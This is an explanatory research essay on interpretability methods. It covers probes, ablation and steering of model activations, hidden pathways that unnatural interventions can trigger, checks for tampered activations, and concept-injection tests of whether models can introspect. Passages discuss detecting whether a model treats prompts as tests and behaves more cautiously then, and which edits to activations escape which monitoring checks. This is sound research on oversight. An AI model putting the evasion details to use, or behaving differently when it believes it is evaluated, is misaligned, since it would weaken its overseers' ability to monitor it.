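The perfect map has nothing to correct, so a researcher would look instead at how the driver uses it. The highway map is a harder case. Correcting its side streets wouldn't help a driver who never takes them, so the test detects no misrepresentation even though most of the map is wrong. Harding could answer that the criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman considers this too narrow, because having a map should help explain trips all over the city.

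Yetman's conditions also don't solve the disjunction problem, since they don't favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night". Harding's test helps somewhat, because if moving the state away from "horse" on photographs of cows improves the network's answers, that favours "horse". So Yetman's conditions are enough to claim that a network uses some information, but claiming that a state is mistaken requires a test like Harding's.

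### Removing the direction that a probe found

The usual test for use is to remove a probe's direction from the activation and see whether the network does worse. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

This makes the dot product with w zero for every input, so the original probe can no longer detect anything. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the information usually survives. Suppose an activation contains a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number. What happens to the output depends on which number the later layers read:

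- If they read the first, the output fails although the information is still there.
- If they read the second, nothing changes although the network is using the information.
- If they answer yes when either number is 1, removing one copy changes nothing, but removing both turns every yes into a no.

Yetman compares the last case to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing only one wouldn't have saved the house.

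Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as parity (whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far). In one network, a probe for parity had an accuracy of 0.987. After Jiang removed the part of the activations that the probe read, a new probe reached 0.988. On a task about nested brackets, one network lost almost a third of its accuracy after the removal, although a new probe still worked perfectly.

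Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. For one pretrained model on the parity task, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the whole set eliminated almost all of it. In Jiang's summary figures, removing the whole set reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

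Harding had warned that this method can also remove information about other properties, and that nonlinear probes may still recover the target. Removing random directions as a comparison controls for the number of directions removed, but not for the other information they carry. This limitation matters less for a network computing parity, where the probed property is the answer the network has to give, than it would for a language model.

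Even when a probe's direction affects the output, much of the reading may come from parts of that direction that have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a probe for true statements changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 learned features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their strong effect on the output changed it on 12.1%. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe changed it on 6.8%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%.

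Training a probe only for accuracy doesn't favour the directions that affect the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with larger effects reduced their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but made steering with them work much better.

### Steering with a probe's direction

Steering tests whether the network uses a direction by adding it to the activations instead of removing it. It resembles Harding's "modify" intervention, except that researchers often don't check what else it changes. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A linear probe could classify each square as empty, holding the current player's piece, or holding the opponent's. When researchers steered the activations to flip a piece, the model predicted moves consistent with the altered board.

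The same model shows that a network may use information on some inputs but not others. Late in a game, it often selects a move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move. A probe could still recover the board at that stage.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, steered six small models that answer questions about images, two of them versions of the same model. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained probes to tell the images apart. They then asked each model to describe an image while adding the probe's direction to its activations.

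One model first described a person crossing a rural road. With steering towards "no person", it described the road, the cornfields and the red barn, but no person. In another description, one man became a man and a woman. These are the success rates for up to 50 images per model and property:

| Property changed | Five models | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a pedestrian | 94–100% | 40 of 40 |
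| Presence of a traffic barrel | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Number of pedestrians | 74–98% | 3 of 38 |
| Number of traffic barrels | 43–71% | 0 of 5 |
| Which of a truck's blinkers is on | 77–100% | 15 of 17 |
| Side of the road a pedestrian is on | 88–100% | 45 of 45 |

The rates are somewhat inflated, because a trial counted as a success if any of several steering strengths worked, and images were excluded if the original description didn't mention the property. Steering did not work for the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was moving, which the probes had also detected poorly.

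Theodoridis and colleagues report that the rest of each description stayed accurate, but their own examples suggest that other details sometimes changed too. When the person disappeared from the description of the rural road, a stop sign also became a yield sign, and in the description of another image, one traffic barrel became two traffic cones. Harding's requirement to leave other information alone is meant to exclude such side effects.

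When Theodoridis and colleagues directly asked DriveFusionQA, a model trained further on driving, how many pedestrians were ahead, it answered 83.4% of the questions about nearby pedestrians correctly, against 20% by chance. It must have used some information about the number of pedestrians, at least for that question. Steering failed to change this number, but that doesn't show that the model ignores it. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have weakened the information's effect on the output, but the steering may also have used the wrong direction, layer or strength.

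Steering strength also limits what we can conclude from a failed test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly, but steering one model along the probe's direction never made it answer truthfully in 1,000 trials at each strength. This limits any increase in truthful answers to less than about 0.3 percentage points, but only at the strengths tested, where the steering vector was at most 8.6% as long as a typical activation.

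Successful steering shows only that the output responds to a push along the direction, and the push may be larger than any difference that real inputs produce. For example, steering InternVL3.5, another of the driving models, changed which blinker it described in 26 of 31 images. Yet when Theodoridis and colleagues asked it directly which blinker was on, it was right only 50% of the time, even for the nearest trucks. A probe on the final layer, at the token from which the model produces its answer, was right 99.9% of the time.

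### Evidence for an observer and use by the network

The blinker probe is strong evidence of which blinker is on, although the model's own answers are no better than guesses. The model's failure to use the information doesn't weaken the evidence, just as a thermometer is good evidence of the temperature even if it isn't connected to the heating. The evidence is limited by the size of the test, which had only 50 images of each kind. Even a perfect score would leave a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% possible, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 17.

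An observer can use such a probe to catch the network's mistakes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that probes could detect failures in medical language models, but adding a fixed direction to the residual stream did not correct those failures. It also cites work on models that call software tools, where a probe had an AUROC of 99% but the model still failed to act.

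"Unused" can be too strong a word for these cases. For some of the driving questions, Theodoridis and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. Using the probabilities of a few related words, such as variants of "none" and "yes", the classifier recovered most of the answers the model had missed. The information had therefore reached the output, but had not made the right word the most probable. In other cases the classifier found nothing useful.

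A reading also isn't true just because the network uses it. When steering removes the pedestrian from the network's description of the image, the altered state affects the output, but the pedestrian is still in the image.

The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the claim. To pick out test prompts from a log, a probe only has to be accurate on prompts like those in the log. To claim that the model treats a prompt as a test, the developer also has to show that changing the information the probe reads changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. For example, if a model behaves more cautiously in tests, moving the activation towards "ordinary use" should make it less cautious, while its grammar and knowledge of the subject stay the same.

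## How perturbed activations differ from natural ones

Steering a network or copying activations into it can show how it normally works only if the edited activation resembles one the network could reach by itself. We can't tell this from a probe's score, because very different activations can have the same score.

### Equal readings from unequal activations

A linear probe gives the same score s to every activation h that satisfies w · h + b = s. These activations form a line if each has two numbers, and a flat surface with 8,191 dimensions if each has 8,192. In the larger case, a steered activation can therefore match a natural one's score and still differ from it in 8,191 independent directions.

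Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, that every natural activation lies in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and that a probe reads the first number. A researcher copies the first number of the natural activation (1, 0) into another natural activation, (0, 1), which produces (1, 1). The probe gives 1, as it does for (1, 0), and the second number is also within the natural range. But (1, 1) is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. A second probe along the direction (0.71, 0.71) would detect this, since it gives 1.41 here and never more than 1 on a natural activation.

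The disc example comes from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). They prove that copying single numbers from one activation to another, when both lie in the same convex region, can produce an activation outside that region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a language model of the standard design almost never produces an activation that some prompt would also produce. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector has zero probability of producing one exactly. Someone could choose the vector to force a match at one token, but adding the same vector at the next token would almost surely not produce another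 match.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, and even a rounding error moves an activation off its exact point, so the distance between steered and natural activations is more informative. Mishra and colleagues applied the algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations to three small language models. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on every steered one, where even the closest candidate was far away. When they made the algorithm accept the closest candidate anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt. The steered activations had therefore moved away from their natural positions without approaching those of another prompt. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

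### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common techniques move activations in language models:

- adding the difference between two average activations, as in much steering;
- replacing an activation with a version rebuilt from learned features;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions along which copying part of an activation from one input to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

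The main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. The baseline was the distance between two samples of natural activations, which also differ a little. All three techniques produced activations whose distance from natural ones exceeded this baseline.

Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. In Geiger and colleagues' adding network, unit 1 has zero weight in the output, so setting it to 100 is unnatural but doesn't change the output. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh.

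Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim that the intervention is meant to support. It can do so by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after an intervention. They construct one in a small network with four inputs, a, b, c and d:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

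unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the B activations steers them towards A:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
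| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both answers to A, but in one of the two cases the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is off in every natural activation. The answers alone therefore don't show that the network normally uses this direction to recognise A.

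Grant and colleagues attribute the effect to the divergence because the effect disappears if they first move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. This check is weaker than it looks. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is halfway between the two natural A activations but is not itself natural, and its sum is zero. Moving there also removes the effect in the other steered case, which worked through unit 1, as a natural A activation does.

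A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts, so tests in other contexts would miss it. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number that represents context. When that number is below 0.75, the activation steered through unit 3 still produces "A". Between 0.75 and 1, the same activation produces "C", which no natural activation would do in that range.

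Whether a divergence is a problem depends on what the experiment is used to claim. Unit 3 doesn't matter to someone who only wants to make the network answer "A". But the same result would mislead someone who wants to know how the network recognises A, or who runs Harding's tests to find out what it represents.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the properties the edit was supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the success rate. On synthetic data, training with the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes absent from their training. Across 30 training runs, divergence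 explained 73% of the variation in that performance.

But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. A small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for recognising which divergences are pernicious.

### The dispute over hidden pathways

Researchers had already disagreed about how seriously to take such pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that copies its input x to its output through three units:

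units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 both varies with the input and affects the output. For x = 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

Suppose a researcher copies information from the second run into the first along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ along this direction because of unit 1, and the copying spreads that difference over both units. The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher has changed the output without changing the unit that normally carries the message.

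Makelov and colleagues argued that the same thing happens in GPT-2. They gave it sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before naming the person to whom John gave something, so the right next word is "Mary". Using DAS, they searched one MLP for a direction that carries the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Copying along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's whole activation did not reduce the preference at all. A direction in the residual stream did much better, with a reduction of 140.7% that fell only to 127.5% in the same test. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

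Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural inputs often vary along directions that later weights partly ignore, so a correct direction can also fail the removal test. When they removed the ignored part from the direction of unit 3 in the three-unit network, copying along the remainder raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

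The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their definition of copying along a direction, the output becomes 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when shortened and rescaled, because its remaining part points the same way. The test therefore does not single out the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

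Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Copying along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, since three components with effects of this size would change it together. Neither side could settle the disagreement, because nobody knew which successful interventions in GPT-2 had worked through the model's normal computation.

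### Planted pathways with known answers

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, obtained known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

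Here x is the input to an MLP, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts, but an intervention that pushes x further along u activates it and can change the answer. Liu and Chen then switch the planted units off. If an intervention that worked before now fails, it had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

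In three versions of the experiment, the pathway drives at least one unit outside its natural range. In the fourth, it spreads over 128 existing units and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

The Hidden-Pathway Contribution detector examines the intervention's downstream effects by rerunning the model with every later MLP unit held within its range in natural runs with the same answer. The score is the drop in the model's preference for that answer, divided by the typical preference in natural runs. For example, if the preference falls from 4 to 1 and is typically 3, the score is 1. A variant first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones to catch unnatural combinations.

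The table shows how well each method separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each range covers the average AUROCs for different models, tasks and versions. The harm test, from earlier work by Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of an edited activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

| Method | Some unit outside its range | Only the combination unnatural |
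|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' harm test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Variant for combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations often did worse than chance at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own computation often takes a larger one. Distance was more useful when they included failed interventions and looked for any that relied mainly on a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84.

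The high scores in the middle column result partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success, which was by switching off the newly planted unit. Holding that unit within its natural range means holding it at zero, which is almost the same as switching it off. The last column is a fairer test, and there the variant did well on some models and tasks, but no method was reliably better than chance on the "he or she" task in Qwen2.5-7B.

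DAS was good at finding planted pathways. On the "he or she" task, when the pathway drove units outside their ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on that pathway. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural later activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that the model normally uses, it succeeded less often, and even with the penalty, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on the planted pathway.

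It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. For every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the usual kinds scored above 1. This seems to support Wu and colleagues, but the same threshold caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural, so such pathways could be common without being detected. One exception supports Makelov and colleagues' worry. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on the "is or are" task scored above 1. These are only candidates, because there is no planted unit to switch off and later layers may react to the clamping itself. The detector also examines only MLP units at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

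### Checking whether a reading comes from a perturbation

An observer who has a positive reading and wants to know whether somebody edited the activations can use several checks. They catch different things:

| Check | Large push | Small push | Activations copied from another prompt | False reading from the network's own processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | Usually | Rarely | No | Only on unusual inputs |
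| Agreement with other directions in the same layer | Often | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Agreement with earlier layers | Often | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Recomputation from the recorded tokens | Yes | If it exceeds rounding differences | Yes | No |

An activation's distance from the average is a weak check for perturbation, because ordinary variation across thousands of dimensions can mask a large change in one direction. Suppose each of 8,192 numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A natural activation is then typically 90.5 from the average, give or take 0.7. A push of length 5 in a random direction raises this to about 90.6, which is well within the natural range, but it shifts a probe's reading along that direction by five standard deviations. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a more accurate model of natural activations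 can help. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) presents a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images, that learns the distribution of natural activations and can be used to keep steered ones close to it.

Comparing several readings can reveal a perturbation that measuring distance alone would miss. If real horses also raise the readings for "animal" and "legs", a high "horse" reading without them is suspicious. This check can also catch some false readings that arise without an outside edit, such as those caused by crosstalk from a saddle feature. An observer can also compare readings with those from earlier layers, since an edit at layer 40 cannot change layer 39 at the same token. But readings also change between layers in natural processing, so the observer has to know how large a change is normal.

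In an earlier example, a researcher copied an activation from a passage about a horse into one about income tax. If the researcher copies the activations at every token of a layer, and the passages are equally long, no check that uses only that layer can detect the edit. The theorem about steering doesn't rule this out, because it applies to adding one fixed vector, and copying makes a different change at each token. Checks on later layers can't detect the edit either, because those layers compute exactly what they would have computed for the horse passage.

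Recomputing the activations does reveal the copying. The observer runs the recorded tokens through an unedited version of the model and compares the new activations with the copied ones. They will differ because the recorded tokens are about income tax. This relies on different prompts having different activations. In addition to their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues tested this in billions of comparisons across six language models and found no exception.

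The comparison needs some tolerance, because even correct runs differ slightly in rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, although the model always chose its most probable token. They therefore set a threshold using runs known to be correct. Their method compresses activations into short fingerprints and compares them with those from a rerun, which can process all the recorded tokens at once. It could detect that a provider had stored a model's weights at only 4 bits per number, with an AUROC above 0.999 from two output tokens. They did not test it on steering. Strong steering should be easy to detect in the same way, but a change smaller than the rounding differences would go undetected.

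A match shows only that the model produces those activations when it processes those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the model and obtain a perfectly matching fingerprint. Similarly, if somebody steers a model until it writes about horses and then runs the finished text through the model without steering, recomputation will reproduce the "horse" reading. In that second run the reading has an external cause, because the text mentions horses. Recomputation also needs an accurate record of the tokens and a trustworthy copy of the weights.

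Even with both, it cannot detect the errors the network makes by itself, because rerunning the network on the same tokens repeats them. In the earlier example, recomputing every reading would expose the 10 injections among the 1,000 occurrences of the horse state, but it would reproduce the 40 caused by cows at night as well as the 950 caused by horses.

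## Whether a network can tell the source of its own state

People and programs outside a network can read its activations, but the network's own later layers also use them, and a language model can answer questions about what it is processing. Suppose an experimenter steers a model's activations towards "bread" while it processes a sentence about a painting. The model might report that somebody interfered, or it might treat "bread" as something mentioned in the text.

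Natural activations are a poor test of whether a network can tell the source of its own state, because the text determines them and a model could answer questions about its state by reading the prompt. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in Llama-3.1-8B, gave the model labelled examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, then trained simple probes on the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, and the probes did about as well as the model, or better.

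Changing the activations while leaving the text alone removes this shortcut, because the text then contains no clue to the right answer.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey calls this method concept injection. It has three steps:

1. Build a vector. Record the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. What remains, v, should represent bread.
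2. Add it. Steer the model with v at one layer while it processes a new prompt, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
3. Ask. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and does so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

A fully correct answer requires detection, naming and attribution. A model detects injections if it outputs "yes" more often when there is an injection than when there isn't. It names the content correctly if it outputs "bread" when the injected concept is bread. It attributes the content correctly if it identifies the experimenter as the source, rather than the text or its own reasoning.

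An injected concept can influence a model's reply without the model recognizing that it was injected. When Lindsey injected "ocean" into a model's activations, one reply denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A strong injection of "dust" made the model mention a faint speck of dust, as if it were really there.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from what it has already written about the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which did best of the Claude models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

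In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A claim of detection is therefore at least about 7 times as likely with an injection as without one. The lack of a successful report is much weaker evidence: if half of the trials contain an injection, it lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

The ability also depends on how the model is asked. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

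### Telling an injection from text and from an intention

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with what they are reading. The model received a sentence while the experimenter injected the concept of an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. One version of the prompt asked for the word the model was thinking about, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. All the models performed both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

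This shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the text. It is weaker evidence that the models could identify the source of the word "bread", because each prompt specified which kind of content to report. Lindsey suggests that the two requests may make the model read from different layers. The injection also makes "bread" a likely answer to any request for a word.

In another experiment, a model misidentified the source of its own state. Lindsey inserted a random word as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the same concept into its activations at the sentence before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations,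 but it couldn't tell that an experimenter had made them match.

### A general shift towards "yes"

Most models say "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts, so anything that weakens this default could look like detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Godet of Mistral-22B, a fairly small model. Steering moved the model towards "yes" when it was asked about injected thoughts, but by a similar amount when it was asked questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

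At the strength that worked best, injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used harder controls on the open model Qwen3-235B. At many layers, the steered model said "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% to detect that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often than that when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so some of the effect remains. But controls that used only simple factual questions would have made the effect look stronger than it was.

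A task that asks for a label instead of a yes or no avoids the problem, because a general shift towards "yes" can't produce the right label. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of that token or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted.

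Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this result. These percentages overstate accuracy for concepts in general because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The models' answers also depended on how the tokens were labelled. When the digits labelling the tokens were in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

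### Detection without reliable naming

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers at any layer.

The models' wrong guesses had little to do with what had been injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The model then has to produce a guess, and either the continuing injection pushes it to the right word or it gives a common, concrete one.

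They tested this by changing the conversation before the question, replacing the model's original reply to the instructions, "Ok," with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." The hint raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4. Correct naming also dropped sharply when they stopped the injection before the model began to answer.

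Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information about content than this account would lead us to expect. They added a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording was fixed. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The model could detect the injection only through the stored results of its earlier processing, which remain available when it processes later tokens.

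With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the test with random vectors of the same size. On average over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten repetitions, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points and random vectors raised it by 0.24, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect. The model's uncertainty may explain part of it, since the concept vectors also moved answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points.

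Researchers tested whether the model could name an injected concept by giving it a shuffled, numbered list of concepts and asking for the number. They used numbers because making the word "truth" more likely doesn't by itself make the right digit more likely. In a late layer, the evidence about which of the nine concepts had been injected reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17, but it varied greatly by concept. With the best prompt, the readings identified "programming" 99.9% of the time when it had been injected, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

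Lederman and Mahowald object that readings like these show that the injected concept persists, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and results from their own prompts support it. A prompt with the false statement that the model's weights had been changed worked about as well as the correct one. In Qwen-32B, the most reliable prompt was only a question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, which a model could answer without knowing about any intervention.

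### The circuits behind detection

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, detects injections, and found two groups of learned features. "Gate" features in later layers are active by default and promote the answer "no". "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to disturbances, each along its own direction. An injection activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes".

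To test this, they reset the gates during injections to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead made the model begin its answer with "Yes" and name a concept, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Most of the information needed for naming therefore does not pass through the gates. This helps to explain how a model can detect an injection and still wrongly guess "apple", since many different carriers act on the same few gates.

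Gemma can detect injections only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, its answers reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. Macar and colleagues removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, on the theory that it also makes the model deny having thoughts. At a weaker injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "yes" from the altered model is right about 90% of the time. Adding a single trained vector instead raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

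Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their ten-position task, but in attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model gave a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which one it gave. When they copied in gate activity from an injection at one position and router activity from an injection at another, the models gave the second position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

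Macar and colleagues had found that switching off whole attention layers made little difference to detection. The two results may be compatible, since Zou's task requires the model to carry information about a location from one token to another and the simpler detection question does not.

### Injections and unusual prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state. A model that detects only that its state is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that identifies an intervention as the cause.

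Singh and colleagues added trials that separate these possibilities. Before explaining the experiment, the prompt insisted at length that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as sushi, and had to bring it up in every reply. Nobody touched the activations. Here is how often three models answered that a thought had been injected when the only other option was that nothing had been:

| Model | No intervention | Real injection | Obsessive prompt |
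|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often mistook the obsessive prompts for injections, bringing the total to four of the five models. A "yes" from Gemma is good evidence that something happened, but between an injection and an obsessive prompt it favours the prompt, with a likelihood ratio of 0.22 for injection over prompt.

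Gemma's low rate on real injections may partly reflect the setup. Singh and colleagues got their best result by injecting at layer 8, while Macar and colleagues, using a somewhat different method, got theirs at layer 37. A better setting could raise the 10.9% but wouldn't change the 48.5%.

The models arguably had no correct option for the obsessive prompts, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. The models still failed. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B attributed 40% of real injections to an injection and 38% to the prompt.

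One would expect these errors from a detector of anything unusual. The gates in Gemma respond to activity in earlier layers, and that activity need not contain any sign of whether a vector or a sentence produced it. Experimenters also build the injected vector from the model's response to text about the concept, so such text may well push the activations in a similar direction.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that manipulating the input changes the hidden states as well. A model that reports an injection when given an obsessive prompt may be right that its state is abnormal and wrong only about the cause. This is a good defence of the claim that models have some access to their own states, and Singh and colleagues grant that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But in making this reply, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that the models tested could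 not reliably identify the source.

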